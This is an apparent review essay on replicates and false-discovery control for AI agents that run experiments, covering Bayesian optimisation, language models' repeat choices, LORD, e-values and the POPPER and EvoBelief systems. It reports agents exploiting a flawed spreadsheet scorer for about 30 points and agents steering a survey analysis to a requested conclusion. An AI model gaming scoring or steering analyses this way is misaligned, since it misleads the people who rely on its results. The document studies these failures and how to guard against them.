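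*Analytical Validation of Telomere Analysis Technology®* reports the sources of variance in a test that measures telomeres, the DNA caps at the ends of chromosomes. The researchers analysed 40 replicates of one sample in eight assays, on different days and with different staff. About 78 per cent of the variance arose within runs, 3 per cent between runs on the same day and 18 per cent between days.

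Suppose a laboratory measured that sample 16 times in one run. Calculated only from the scatter within that run, the standard error would be about 101 base pairs, the units of DNA length. Including the variation between runs and days raises it to 234, and more repeats in that run could not bring it below 211. Spreading the 16 measurements over eight days would reduce it to about 125.

The number of readings can also exceed the number of independent repeats. In *A Multi-center Study on the Reproducibility of Drug-Response Assays*, one centre repeated its measurements after two years, with new batches of materials and a newly recruited scientist alongside an original one. They prepared the cells three times and measured each preparation three times, so they had nine readings but only three independent repeats. A hydrogen laboratory would confuse the two if it sampled the gas in one vial three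 times and counted the samples as three replicates.

Results often change when other laboratories repeat the work. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* reports three experiments, with four outcome measures, repeated in several laboratories. The direction of the overall effect reappeared in 10 of 12 cases, but its size and statistical significance both held in only 7. Catalysts may be more predictable than insects, so these rates can't be assumed to apply to chemistry. Still, a claim that an ingredient works in general needs to be tested in several laboratories. One robot can do only part of this, by changing the day, the stock solutions and the lot of catalyst.

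### A budget of 48 vials

Suppose an agent screens 16 recipes once each and then does eight confirmation runs on each of the top four. This takes 48 vials, or three batches. Each average of eight runs has a standard error of 15/√8, or about 5.3.

The agent must leave the screening run out of that average, because a recipe reaches the top four partly by luck. If all 16 recipes have a true yield of 100, the highest screening reading will be about 126.5. Averaging it with the eight confirmation runs would inflate that recipe's average by 2.9 (26.5/9) and reduce the standard error only from 5.3 to 5.0.

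The winner's curse applies again, though less strongly, when the agent picks the best of the four averages. If the four recipes are equally good, the highest average will be about 5.5 too high. The laboratory can use these averages to choose a recipe, but it needs further runs of that recipe for an unbiased estimate of its yield. The comparison between finalists is also fairly coarse, because two recipes' true yields must differ by about 21 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

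The 32 confirmation runs fill two batches, with four vials of each recipe in each batch. Cutting from eight runs per recipe to seven would make room for two anchors per batch and raise the standard error only to 5.7. If the agent wants to claim that a particular ingredient helps, it should replace one of the finalists with a matched control.

### Letting a statistical model choose the replicates

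Bayesian optimisation can decide run by run whether to repeat a recipe, if its model includes the noise. If we ignore neighbouring recipes, the model estimates a recipe's true yield with the earlier formula, using s²/n in place of s² for the average of n runs. Suppose again that true yields average 100, and that their standard deviation (T) and that of the noise (s) are both 15. A recipe with a single reading of 137.5 has an estimated yield of 118.7, as before, with an uncertainty of 10.6. A recipe that averages 125 over eight runs has an estimated yield of 122.2, with an uncertainty of 5. The software should recommend the second recipe, although the first has the highest reading.

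This model can include the screening runs because it corrects each estimate by pulling it towards the expected yield, which a plain average does not do. A full Gaussian process also uses the readings of similar recipes.

In *Replication or exploration?*, Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) choose the next run by predicting how uncertain the model would still be, across the whole range of conditions, after each possible run. They pick the run that leaves the least uncertainty. In one example with five conditions already measured, the best sixth run is a repeat under one pattern of noise and a new condition under another. Their rule also accounts for later runs, since a new condition tested now can be repeated later.

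That rule is meant to make the model accurate everywhere. A search for a high yield needs a rule such as expected improvement over the best modelled average, which concentrates experiments on promising recipes.

Recipes with more variable results need more repeats. *Batch Bayesian Optimization for Replicable Experimental Design* (2023) presents a method that chooses both the conditions in a batch and the number of replicates of each, so that every average is equally precise. A standard error of 5 would require 12 vials of the main model branch's best recipe in Liverpool, which had a standard deviation of 17, and three vials of the chemists' recipe, which had a standard deviation of 8.

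*Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions* (2025) points out that the returns from replication diminish quickly. Going from one run to four halves the standard error, but halving it again takes another 12 runs.

All these methods need a sound estimate of the noise. When Ramos and colleagues used a language model in place of the Gaussian process, they estimated its uncertainty from the spread of its predictions, scaled by a factor of five. That spread does not come from repeated experiments, so a laboratory should check it against real replicates before using it to allocate runs.

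### Dividing repeats among close contenders

Giving every finalist eight runs is simple but wastes runs if one is clearly behind. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) cites older work on this problem, including a method from Chen and colleagues (2000) for finding the best of several simulated options. The method gives each rival runs in proportion to (s/d)², where s is its noise and d is how far it trails the leader. When the noise is equal, the leader gets slightly more runs than its closest rival.

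Suppose four finalists average 125, 120, 115 and 105, each with noise of 15. The method would divide 32 runs among them as roughly 14, 14, 3 and 1. The gaps between the averages are uncertain, so the software should start with several runs of each finalist and update the division after every batch. Otherwise a good recipe with an unlucky average could get too few runs to correct it.

An easier scheme drops the weaker half at each stage. The agent runs each of the four finalists four times, keeps the best two and runs each of those eight more times. This also takes 32 vials. The luck that got a survivor through the earlier stage doesn't affect its last eight runs.

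Methods like these can use most of the budget to determine which of two almost equally good recipes is better. The laboratory should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter in practice. If the top two recipes differ by less than that, it can stop testing and choose the cheaper or more consistent one.

### Evidence from software agents

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (November 2026), the study of self-improving agents by Zeng and colleagues, tests how far noise limits such a search. It uses software and office-type tasks, plus some question-answering and simulated household tasks, but no laboratory experiments. The hypothesis is that these agents stall because their loops can't identify which changes are improvements, not because the agents fail to propose good ones. Zeng and colleagues define resolution as the smallest true improvement that an evaluation can reliably distinguish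 from noise.

Selecting candidates on a single attempt was no better than chance when the true differences between them were small. Language models that judged the full record of an attempt did not help, picking the better of two candidates only 45 to 49 per cent of the time.

Replication improved the results when Zeng and colleagues reran one of the loops with 16 scoring runs per candidate instead of one. The average final test score rose from 61.4 to 64.4 per cent, and the best from 64.8 to 72.7 per cent. With single runs, an ordinary candidate sometimes scored as high as 80 per cent by luck. Later candidates could not beat that score, and the search stalled within four rounds. Averaging removed most of these misleading high scores but required 16 times as many scoring runs.

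The study also shows that replicates can miss flaws in the scoring. One spreadsheet test read cells containing formulas as empty, so an agent could gain about 30 percentage points by writing plain values instead. That gain would persist through any number of repeats. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains above 3 points, adding one sentence to the original instructions reproduced a median of 90 per cent of the gain. Where the researchers could repair the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

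The results support using replicates in a laboratory loop, but not a particular number of them. A pass-or-fail software score carries less information than a hydrogen reading.

### When a new recipe is worth more than a repeat

Whether a replicate wastes a vial depends on how much the recipes differ compared with the noise. The table compares the two-stage plan with a search that tests a different recipe in each of the 48 vials. The figures are approximate and assume that the agent can think of 48 recipes as promising as the original 16, with an average true yield of 100.

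| Standard deviation of true yields | 48 recipes once: true yield of the pick | 48 recipes once: winning reading | Two stages: true yield of the pick | Two stages: winning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 107 | 137 | 110 | 113 |
| 15 | 124 | 147 | 124 | 126 |
| 30 | 160 | 175 | 152 | 153 |

Exploration finds a better recipe when the recipes differ widely, while confirmation does better when they are similar. In every row, the two-stage plan estimates the yield much more accurately, so a laboratory that prefers to explore should still confirm its best recipe before reporting a yield.

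Karim and Keon found the same dependence in Wellocate, a simulated search for good protein variants. In each campaign, the agent gets 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and then nominates one candidate. One set of candidates, the grid, is artificial, and the others come from real measurements of two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. The standard deviation of the noise is about 7 per cent of the true value.

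On the grid, a simple scripted search did best when it used one of its four places each round for a repeat. On both proteins, PhoQ and GB1, it did best with no planned repeats until the researchers raised the noise to about four times its normal level for PhoQ and eight times for GB1. The results differ because the top candidates are closer together on the grid, where the ten best lie within 0.32 noise standard deviations of the leader, compared with 2.95 for GB1 and 6.80 for PhoQ.

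The language models did not match their repeats to these conditions:

| Searcher | Repeats on the grid | True value of pick, grid | Repeats on GB1 | True value of pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
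| Scripted search | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The first three models used most of their budget on repeats, and at least half of it even when the readings had no noise. They seem to have repeated measurements because they failed to come up with new candidates. Giving them a list of untried candidates cut their repeats on the grid by 18 to 31 percentage points. On GB1, the list raised the value of the picks made by Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units.

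Gemini 3.1 Pro retested too little on the grid, where 78 per cent of its final picks rested on a single reading. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns with the last round devoted to retesting its leading candidates. This recovered only about 23 per cent of what it had lost by nominating the wrong candidate, because the round had four places and the model had measured dozens of candidates only once. They suggest retesting candidates throughout the campaign.

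The proportions of repeats that worked best in Wellocate may be too low for a real laboratory. The simulation has no drift or differences between plates, which repeats could help detect. It also treats a repeat as using the same resources as a new variant, whereas a real laboratory has to make the new variant first.

Better equipment may be cheaper than either choice, because halving the standard deviation of the noise improves precision as much as running four times as many replicates.

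### Prompts and enforced rules

A laboratory can prompt the model to request replicates, as the Liverpool team did, or build the requirement into the software that sends orders to the robot. A prompt lets the model decide which recipes to repeat, but the model can misapply or ignore the instruction.

When Karim and Keon told three models how large the measurement error was and how averaging reduces it, the models' final picks did not consistently improve, and the share of repeats, already too high, rose by another 1 to 6 percentage points. They did not give this explanation to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that repeated too little. None of their prompts told a model to make repeats, so the experiment doesn't show that a direct instruction would fail.

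Software enforcement makes most sense for rules that should apply to every batch, however the model interprets the results. Software can reserve places for anchors and controls, shuffle the vials, and block the label "confirmed" until a recipe has the required number of fresh runs. These rules would still hold when the model's analysis tool crashes, or when the model has a reason to favor lucky readings, as in the dye campaigns.

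A crude rule can backfire, however. Karim and Keon tried limiting repeats but dropped the limit after trial runs because the agents, given no better option, proposed new candidates that mostly did not work. It is more workable for the software to reserve a few places in each batch for confirmation and for the model or a statistical method to choose which leading candidates fill them.

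## Statistical rules for a sequence of hypotheses

Replicates reduce the noise in a comparison, but they don't correct for how often an agent checks its data or how many hypotheses it tests. Checking repeatedly and testing many hypotheses both produce extra false confirmations, even when every run is sound and every comparison has a matched control.

### Checking after every batch

Suppose an agent compares a changed recipe with a control in ten equal groups of runs, and the change does nothing. If the agent tests once at the 5 per cent level, after all the runs, the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent. If it tests all the data so far after each group and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 19 per cent. With two checks the chance is about 8 per cent, and with five it is about 14 per cent. If the agent keeps collecting data and testing without limit, it will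 eventually get a false alarm.

One remedy is to demand stronger evidence at every check. For ten checks, raising the threshold from 1.96 to about 2.56 standard errors brings the overall false-positive rate back to 5 per cent. But the laboratory has to fix the number of checks in advance, so an agent may not add an eleventh group because the result at the tenth check was nearly significant.

### Eighty-nine hypotheses in one campaign

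If all 89 hypotheses that Yeow and colleagues counted in the 33-batch Liverpool sequence were false, the agent would confirm four or five on average by testing each at the 5 per cent level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false confirmation would be 99 per cent. Many of the hypotheses overlapped, which doesn't change the average but makes false confirmations more likely to cluster.

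The strictest correction divides the 5 per cent threshold among the 89 tests, so each needs a p-value below 0.00056. This keeps the chance of even one false confirmation below 5 per cent. But detecting a gain of one standard deviation with 80 per cent power then takes about 37 runs per arm instead of 16.

A laboratory may tolerate a few false confirmations if most of the others are true. In that case it can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of confirmed hypotheses that are false:

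FDR = E[V / max(R, 1)]

R is the number of confirmed hypotheses, and V is the number of those that are false. The usual procedure sorts all the p-values and uses the whole list to set a threshold. An agent in a closed loop doesn't have the whole list, because it has to act on each hypothesis before it generates the next.

Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, builds a research system around LORD, a method for hypotheses that arrive one at a time. LORD treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each discovery earns some back. The p-value threshold for test number t is:

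α_t = γ_t W₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γ_(t − τ) over earlier discoveries)

α is the target rate, W₀ is the starting budget, and τ is the index of the test that produced a discovery. The weights γ₁, γ₂, ... add up to 1 and shrink over time, so a recent discovery raises the threshold more than an old one.

In Sargsyan's example, the target is 5 per cent and W₀ is 0.005. The first threshold is 0.00027. The first hypothesis passes with a p-value of 0.00009, which raises the second threshold to 0.00247. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would pass an ordinary 5 per cent test but fails here. The third threshold drops to 0.00057.

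The method becomes very strict after many tests without a discovery. With the same settings and no discoveries in the first 88 tests, the threshold for the 89th would be about 0.000002, and detecting a gain of one standard deviation would take about 62 runs per arm. If the 88th test had produced the first discovery, the 89th would need about 30 runs per arm. An agent should therefore test its most promising hypotheses first.

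Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses and found a false discovery rate near 1 per cent with LORD, against 41 per cent when every test used the 5 per cent threshold. The LORD rate was far below the 5 per cent target, which suggests that LORD was stricter than necessary and so probably missed some real effects.

LORD also assumes that the p-value of a false hypothesis is independent of earlier results. Sargsyan's system therefore reserves separate data for each hypothesis before testing begins, and runs each test with fixed software instead of code written by the language model. In a laboratory, separate data means more vials. The 33 Liverpool batches contained 528 vials, or about six per hypothesis, but an ordinary test at the 5 per cent level needs 32 to detect a gain of one standard deviation, so a campaign of that size could not properly test all its hypotheses.

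The agent can still use untested hypotheses to decide what to try next, and save formal tests for the few it intends to report. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), for example, a language model proposes a limited list of hypotheses, and software then tests each one on new data. The correction has to cover only the listed hypotheses, because the new data were not used to choose them.

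### Evidence that an agent can check at any time

An e-value is a measure of evidence against a null hypothesis, such as "this change does nothing". It is never negative, and it averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the money an agent holds after starting with one unit and betting against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the null is true. In that case, the chance that the agent ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, the agent could stop at 20 and make a profit on average, which fair odds rule out. Because the limit covers the whole sequence of runs, the agent can check after every run and stop when it likes.

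In the yield example, suppose the control's true yield is known to be 100, the noise has a standard deviation of 15, and the hypothesis is that a change raises the yield by one standard deviation. For each run of the changed recipe, let z = (reading − 100) / 15. The e-value for that run is the probability density of the reading if the gain is real, divided by its density if there is no gain:

exp(−(z − 1)² / 2) / exp(−z² / 2) = exp(z − 0.5)

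The agent multiplies these factors together as runs come in, and confirms the hypothesis when the product reaches 20. One reading of 130 has z = 2 and gives a factor of exp(1.5), or 4.5, which is far below 20. Three readings that average 122.5 have a mean z of 1.5 and give a product of exp(3), or 20.1, which is just enough. Any reading below 107.5 reduces the product. A single run could confirm the hypothesis only with a reading above about 152.

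This freedom to stop makes the test less likely to detect a real gain in a given number of runs. A fixed one-sided 5 per cent test with seven runs would detect the gain 84 per cent of the time. The e-value test would detect it only about 62 per cent of the time within seven runs, and would need a limit of about ten runs to reach 80 per cent. With that limit, it would use between six and seven runs on average when the gain is real, because clear cases finish early. If the control's yield is unknown and each run needs a fresh control beside it, an e-value test with no limit takes about 14 pairs on average, or 28 vials.

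The experimenter has to fix the hypothesised gain beforehand, but a wrong guess only makes real effects harder to detect and doesn't raise the rate of false alarms. If the true gain is less than half a standard deviation, for example, the product will tend to shrink towards zero. A low e-value in this test is therefore evidence against a gain of 15, but not against every gain.

### What the e-value assumes

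The calculation requires a good estimate of the noise. If the true standard deviation is 22.5 and the agent uses 15, each factor averages 1.87 instead of 1 when the change has no effect, so the product tends to grow anyway. Eight repeats of one recipe can easily give an error that large, so it is safer to use a higher standard deviation than the one estimated from the repeats.

Runs in the same batch can share an error. Suppose a bright lamp adds 15 to every reading, and the agent compares sixteen vials of a useless recipe with the stored control value of 100. The product would be around exp(8), or nearly 3,000. Controls in the same batch would cancel the lamp's effect, but they would not cancel the effect of a badly mixed stock solution used only in the changed recipe. To guard against a bad stock, the agent should treat the whole batch as one observation and repeat the test with a new stock.

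The agent can use past results to choose the next experiment, but it can't look at new results and then choose which of them to count. If it runs two vials of a useless recipe each time and keeps only the better reading, the factor for each pair averages 1.52, and the product after eight pairs averages 28. Counting the reading that first drew attention to a recipe has a similar effect, because of the winner's curse.

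One faulty reading can also dominate a product. *CADS* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage by capping the factor that any single reading can contribute, based on the share of readings that might be corrupt. In the yield example, if one reading in ten could be wrong by any amount, the cap would be about 2.4, and a hypothesis would need at least four runs to reach 20.

They tested the method in simulated screens of 6,000 genes, in which random errors raised 10 per cent of the readings. The target false discovery rate was 10 per cent.

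| Method | False discovery rate | Real effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard procedure using p-values | 37% | 82% |
| E-values without a cap | 25% | 71% |
| E-values with a cap | 0.01% | 40% |

Capping the e-values removed almost all the false discoveries but also lost nearly half of the real effects that uncapped e-values found. The cap protects against occasional bad readings, but not against a fault that corrupts every reading of a gene. In an example from Chen and colleagues, three such readings raise a false hypothesis above the threshold despite the cap.

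Their method can also test many hypotheses together. With 89 hypotheses and a 5 per cent target, the software confirms the k hypotheses with the highest e-values if each e-value is at least 89 / (0.05 × k). A hypothesis confirmed alone needs an e-value of at least 1,780, while ten confirmed together need at least 178 each. Unlike LORD, this rule works even when tests share controls or other data. The laboratory has to list every hypothesis before the campaign, which doesn't suit an agent that thinks of new ones during it. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) develops methods for hypotheses that a scientist or language model forms one after another.

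### POPPER

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses e-values. It is called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that tests can refute a theory but never prove it. POPPER takes a hypothesis in ordinary language, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (an immune signal). One language-model agent proposes a measurable consequence to test. A checker rejects the test if it is not relevant enough to the hypothesis. Another agent then writes code to run the test on existing data and returns a p-value.

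The software converts each p-value into an e-value with a formula that needs no model of the noise:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

The published ZAP70 example is consistent with κ = 0.5, at which a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the evidence by only 2.2 and a p-value of 1 halves it. The first test had a p-value of 1 and took the total to 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third test produced no result, and a p-value of 0.00047 in the fourth took the total to 30.78, past the threshold of 10 for a 10 per cent error rate. That total is correct only if the third test also halved the evidence.

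Huang and colleagues measured false confirmations by shuffling the data so that no real relationships remained. They used one general benchmark, DiscoveryBench, and two sets of hypotheses about genes and immune signals. The target error rate was 10 per cent.

| Version | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
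| Older method of combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER met its target error rate within the precision of the study and confirmed between 58 and 64 per cent of the true hypotheses. The error rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses was 78 per cent with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku. The mathematics guarantees the error rate only if each test is valid and relevant, which depends on the language model that decides what to test and how.

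Shuffling also makes the task easier because it removes misleading correlations along with real ones. In unshuffled data, two variables can be correlated because a third affects both, so POPPER's error rate on false hypotheses could be higher there.

If one in ten hypotheses were true, only about 40 per cent of POPPER's confirmations would be correct, even with a 10 per cent error rate. Huang and colleagues warn about this and suggest using the e-values to control the false discovery rate, but they did not test this. They also did not test POPPER in a laboratory, where each new p-value would require new runs.

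### EvoBelief

A simpler rule is to make the agent predict a new result before seeing it. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores what a language model learns about its surroundings as testable rules. The observation that suggested a rule is never enough to support it. In most settings, a rule needs support from at least two separate episodes involving different objects before the agent can rely on it.

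In DiscoveryWorld, a simulated science environment, one successful prediction is enough to validate a law. In its Reactor Lab task, the agent must tune a reactor to the right frequency for a crystal. The agent measures several crystals, fits competing laws, and records each law's prediction for an untested crystal. In one case, the remaining law predicted 3,309.5 hertz and the reactor started at 3,310 hertz. The EvoBelief system validated a law in 18 of 24 attempts and completed the task in 17, while the three systems compared with it never completed the task.

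A single correct prediction is strong evidence here because the prediction is precise. The reactor starts only within 2 hertz of the right frequency, and the correct answers ranged over thousands of hertz, so a wrong law would rarely succeed by luck. In the yield example, by contrast, a prediction that the changed recipe will beat the control comes true half the time even if the change does nothing.

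EvoBelief's failures also suggest that the rule depends on readings with little noise. In five of the six attempts that failed to validate a law, the law involved a radiation reading with a random background. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that settings with random variation need statistical tests instead of a count of successes. In a separate grid-world task with no randomness, removing the requirement for independent support barely changed the success rate, which was 68.3 per cent of episodes without it and 69.6 per cent with it. That result can't show whether the requirement would help in a noisy laboratory.

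### The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) focuses on recording how an agent reaches its verdicts. Its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol gives each hypothesis a log whose entries nobody can delete. The agent states a probability that the hypothesis is true when proposing it, and can change that number only by attaching a piece of evidence. The software allows the verdict "supported" at a probability of 0.8 or above and "refuted" at 0.2 or below. The agent can also shelve a hypothesis as "dormant". A reader can use the log to trace every verdict to the evidence behind it.

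This would make single-run confirmation easy to spot but wouldn't prevent it. The agent chooses the probabilities itself and, for computed results, certifies that its own evidence is sound. Takahara and Mizoguchi ran it on computational materials problems, with three runs per condition in their main comparison, and did not measure how often its verdicts were wrong. They suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor.

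The starting probability strongly affects how much evidence a verdict needs. Moving from 0.7 to the threshold of 0.8 requires evidence that multiplies the odds by only 1.7. In the yield example, a single reading of 116 would be enough, and a useless change produces a reading at least that high 15 per cent of the time. Hypotheses the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold.

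Every hypothesis in which the agent's initial confidence was above 0.7 ended as "supported". Takahara and Mizoguchi say that the agent may have been right to be confident, or may not have tested these hypotheses severely enough. Combining the log with e-values calculated by separate software would help to settle the question, because e-values don't depend on the agent's initial confidence.

### Looking for refutation first

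Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue that agents should try to refute a claim before they build a case for it. A coding agent can test its program, they say, and each failure rules something out, but an agent that keeps reanalysing one scientific dataset rules out very little. It can change the sample, the adjustments or the statistical model until it finds a publishable result, and readers never see the analyses that would have undermined that result.

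Fa and Culjak propose that any claim an agent helps to draw from existing data should come with the best attempt to refute it. Researchers have always known that they should try to refute their own claims, but doing so took time. Fa and Culjak argue that this is no longer an excuse, because an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can also produce the most relevant attempts to refute it.

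To show how easily analyses can be steered, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Each reported the result it was told to find. The first agent estimated that symptoms fell by 0.045 points on a 27-point scale for every 10 units of vitamin D. The second estimated a rise of 0.005 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.050 to +0.060. The agents' conclusions disagree, but their estimates are compatible, because the second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate. The second analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect, and its agent reported this as no evidence of a link. The demonstration shows that agents can produce opposite conclusions on request, but it didn't test how often they would do so unprompted.

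The argument that refutation takes few resources is strongest for claims that existing data can contradict. In Liverpool, a simple check of readings already in the record would have refuted the model's false statement about a "plateau" without using any vials. When refutation requires new experiments, it takes as many resources as any other test. Fa and Culjak want agents to design such experiments too, but a laboratory with six vials per hypothesis can run them only for its most important claims.

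Trying too hard to refute hypotheses can also eliminate true ones, a risk that Fa and Culjak don't discuss. Suppose an agent compares each change with a control in up to five single runs, and drops the change the first time it fails to beat the control. The agent would keep only 3 per cent of useless changes, but also only 25 per cent of changes that really raise the yield by 15. If it instead averaged all five comparisons, and set the threshold to keep the same 3 per cent of useless changes, it would keep 39 per cent of the real improvements. It would still lose most of them, because five pairs of vials are too few.

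A prediction may also fail for reasons other than a false hypothesis. An early version of EvoBelief correctly worked out which soil nutrients a plant needed, then rejected the rule because nothing grew, even though the soil contained no seed. Wang and colleagues changed the software so that a lack of growth counted against a rule only after the agent had planted a seed and waited long enough. In a chemistry laboratory, the equivalent is to confirm that the robot dispensed the ingredient and that the control worked before counting a poor reading against the hypothesis.

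The e-value calculation can limit how often the agent discards a real effect. If the true gain is at least 15, the chance that the product of exp(z − 0.5) ever falls to 1/20 is at most 5 per cent. The agent can therefore reject a gain of that size if the product falls to 1/20, confirm an improvement if it reaches 20, and record anything in between as unresolved. Three readings that average 92.5 would be just enough for rejection, while a single reading of 92.5 would give a product of 0.37 and leave the result unresolved.
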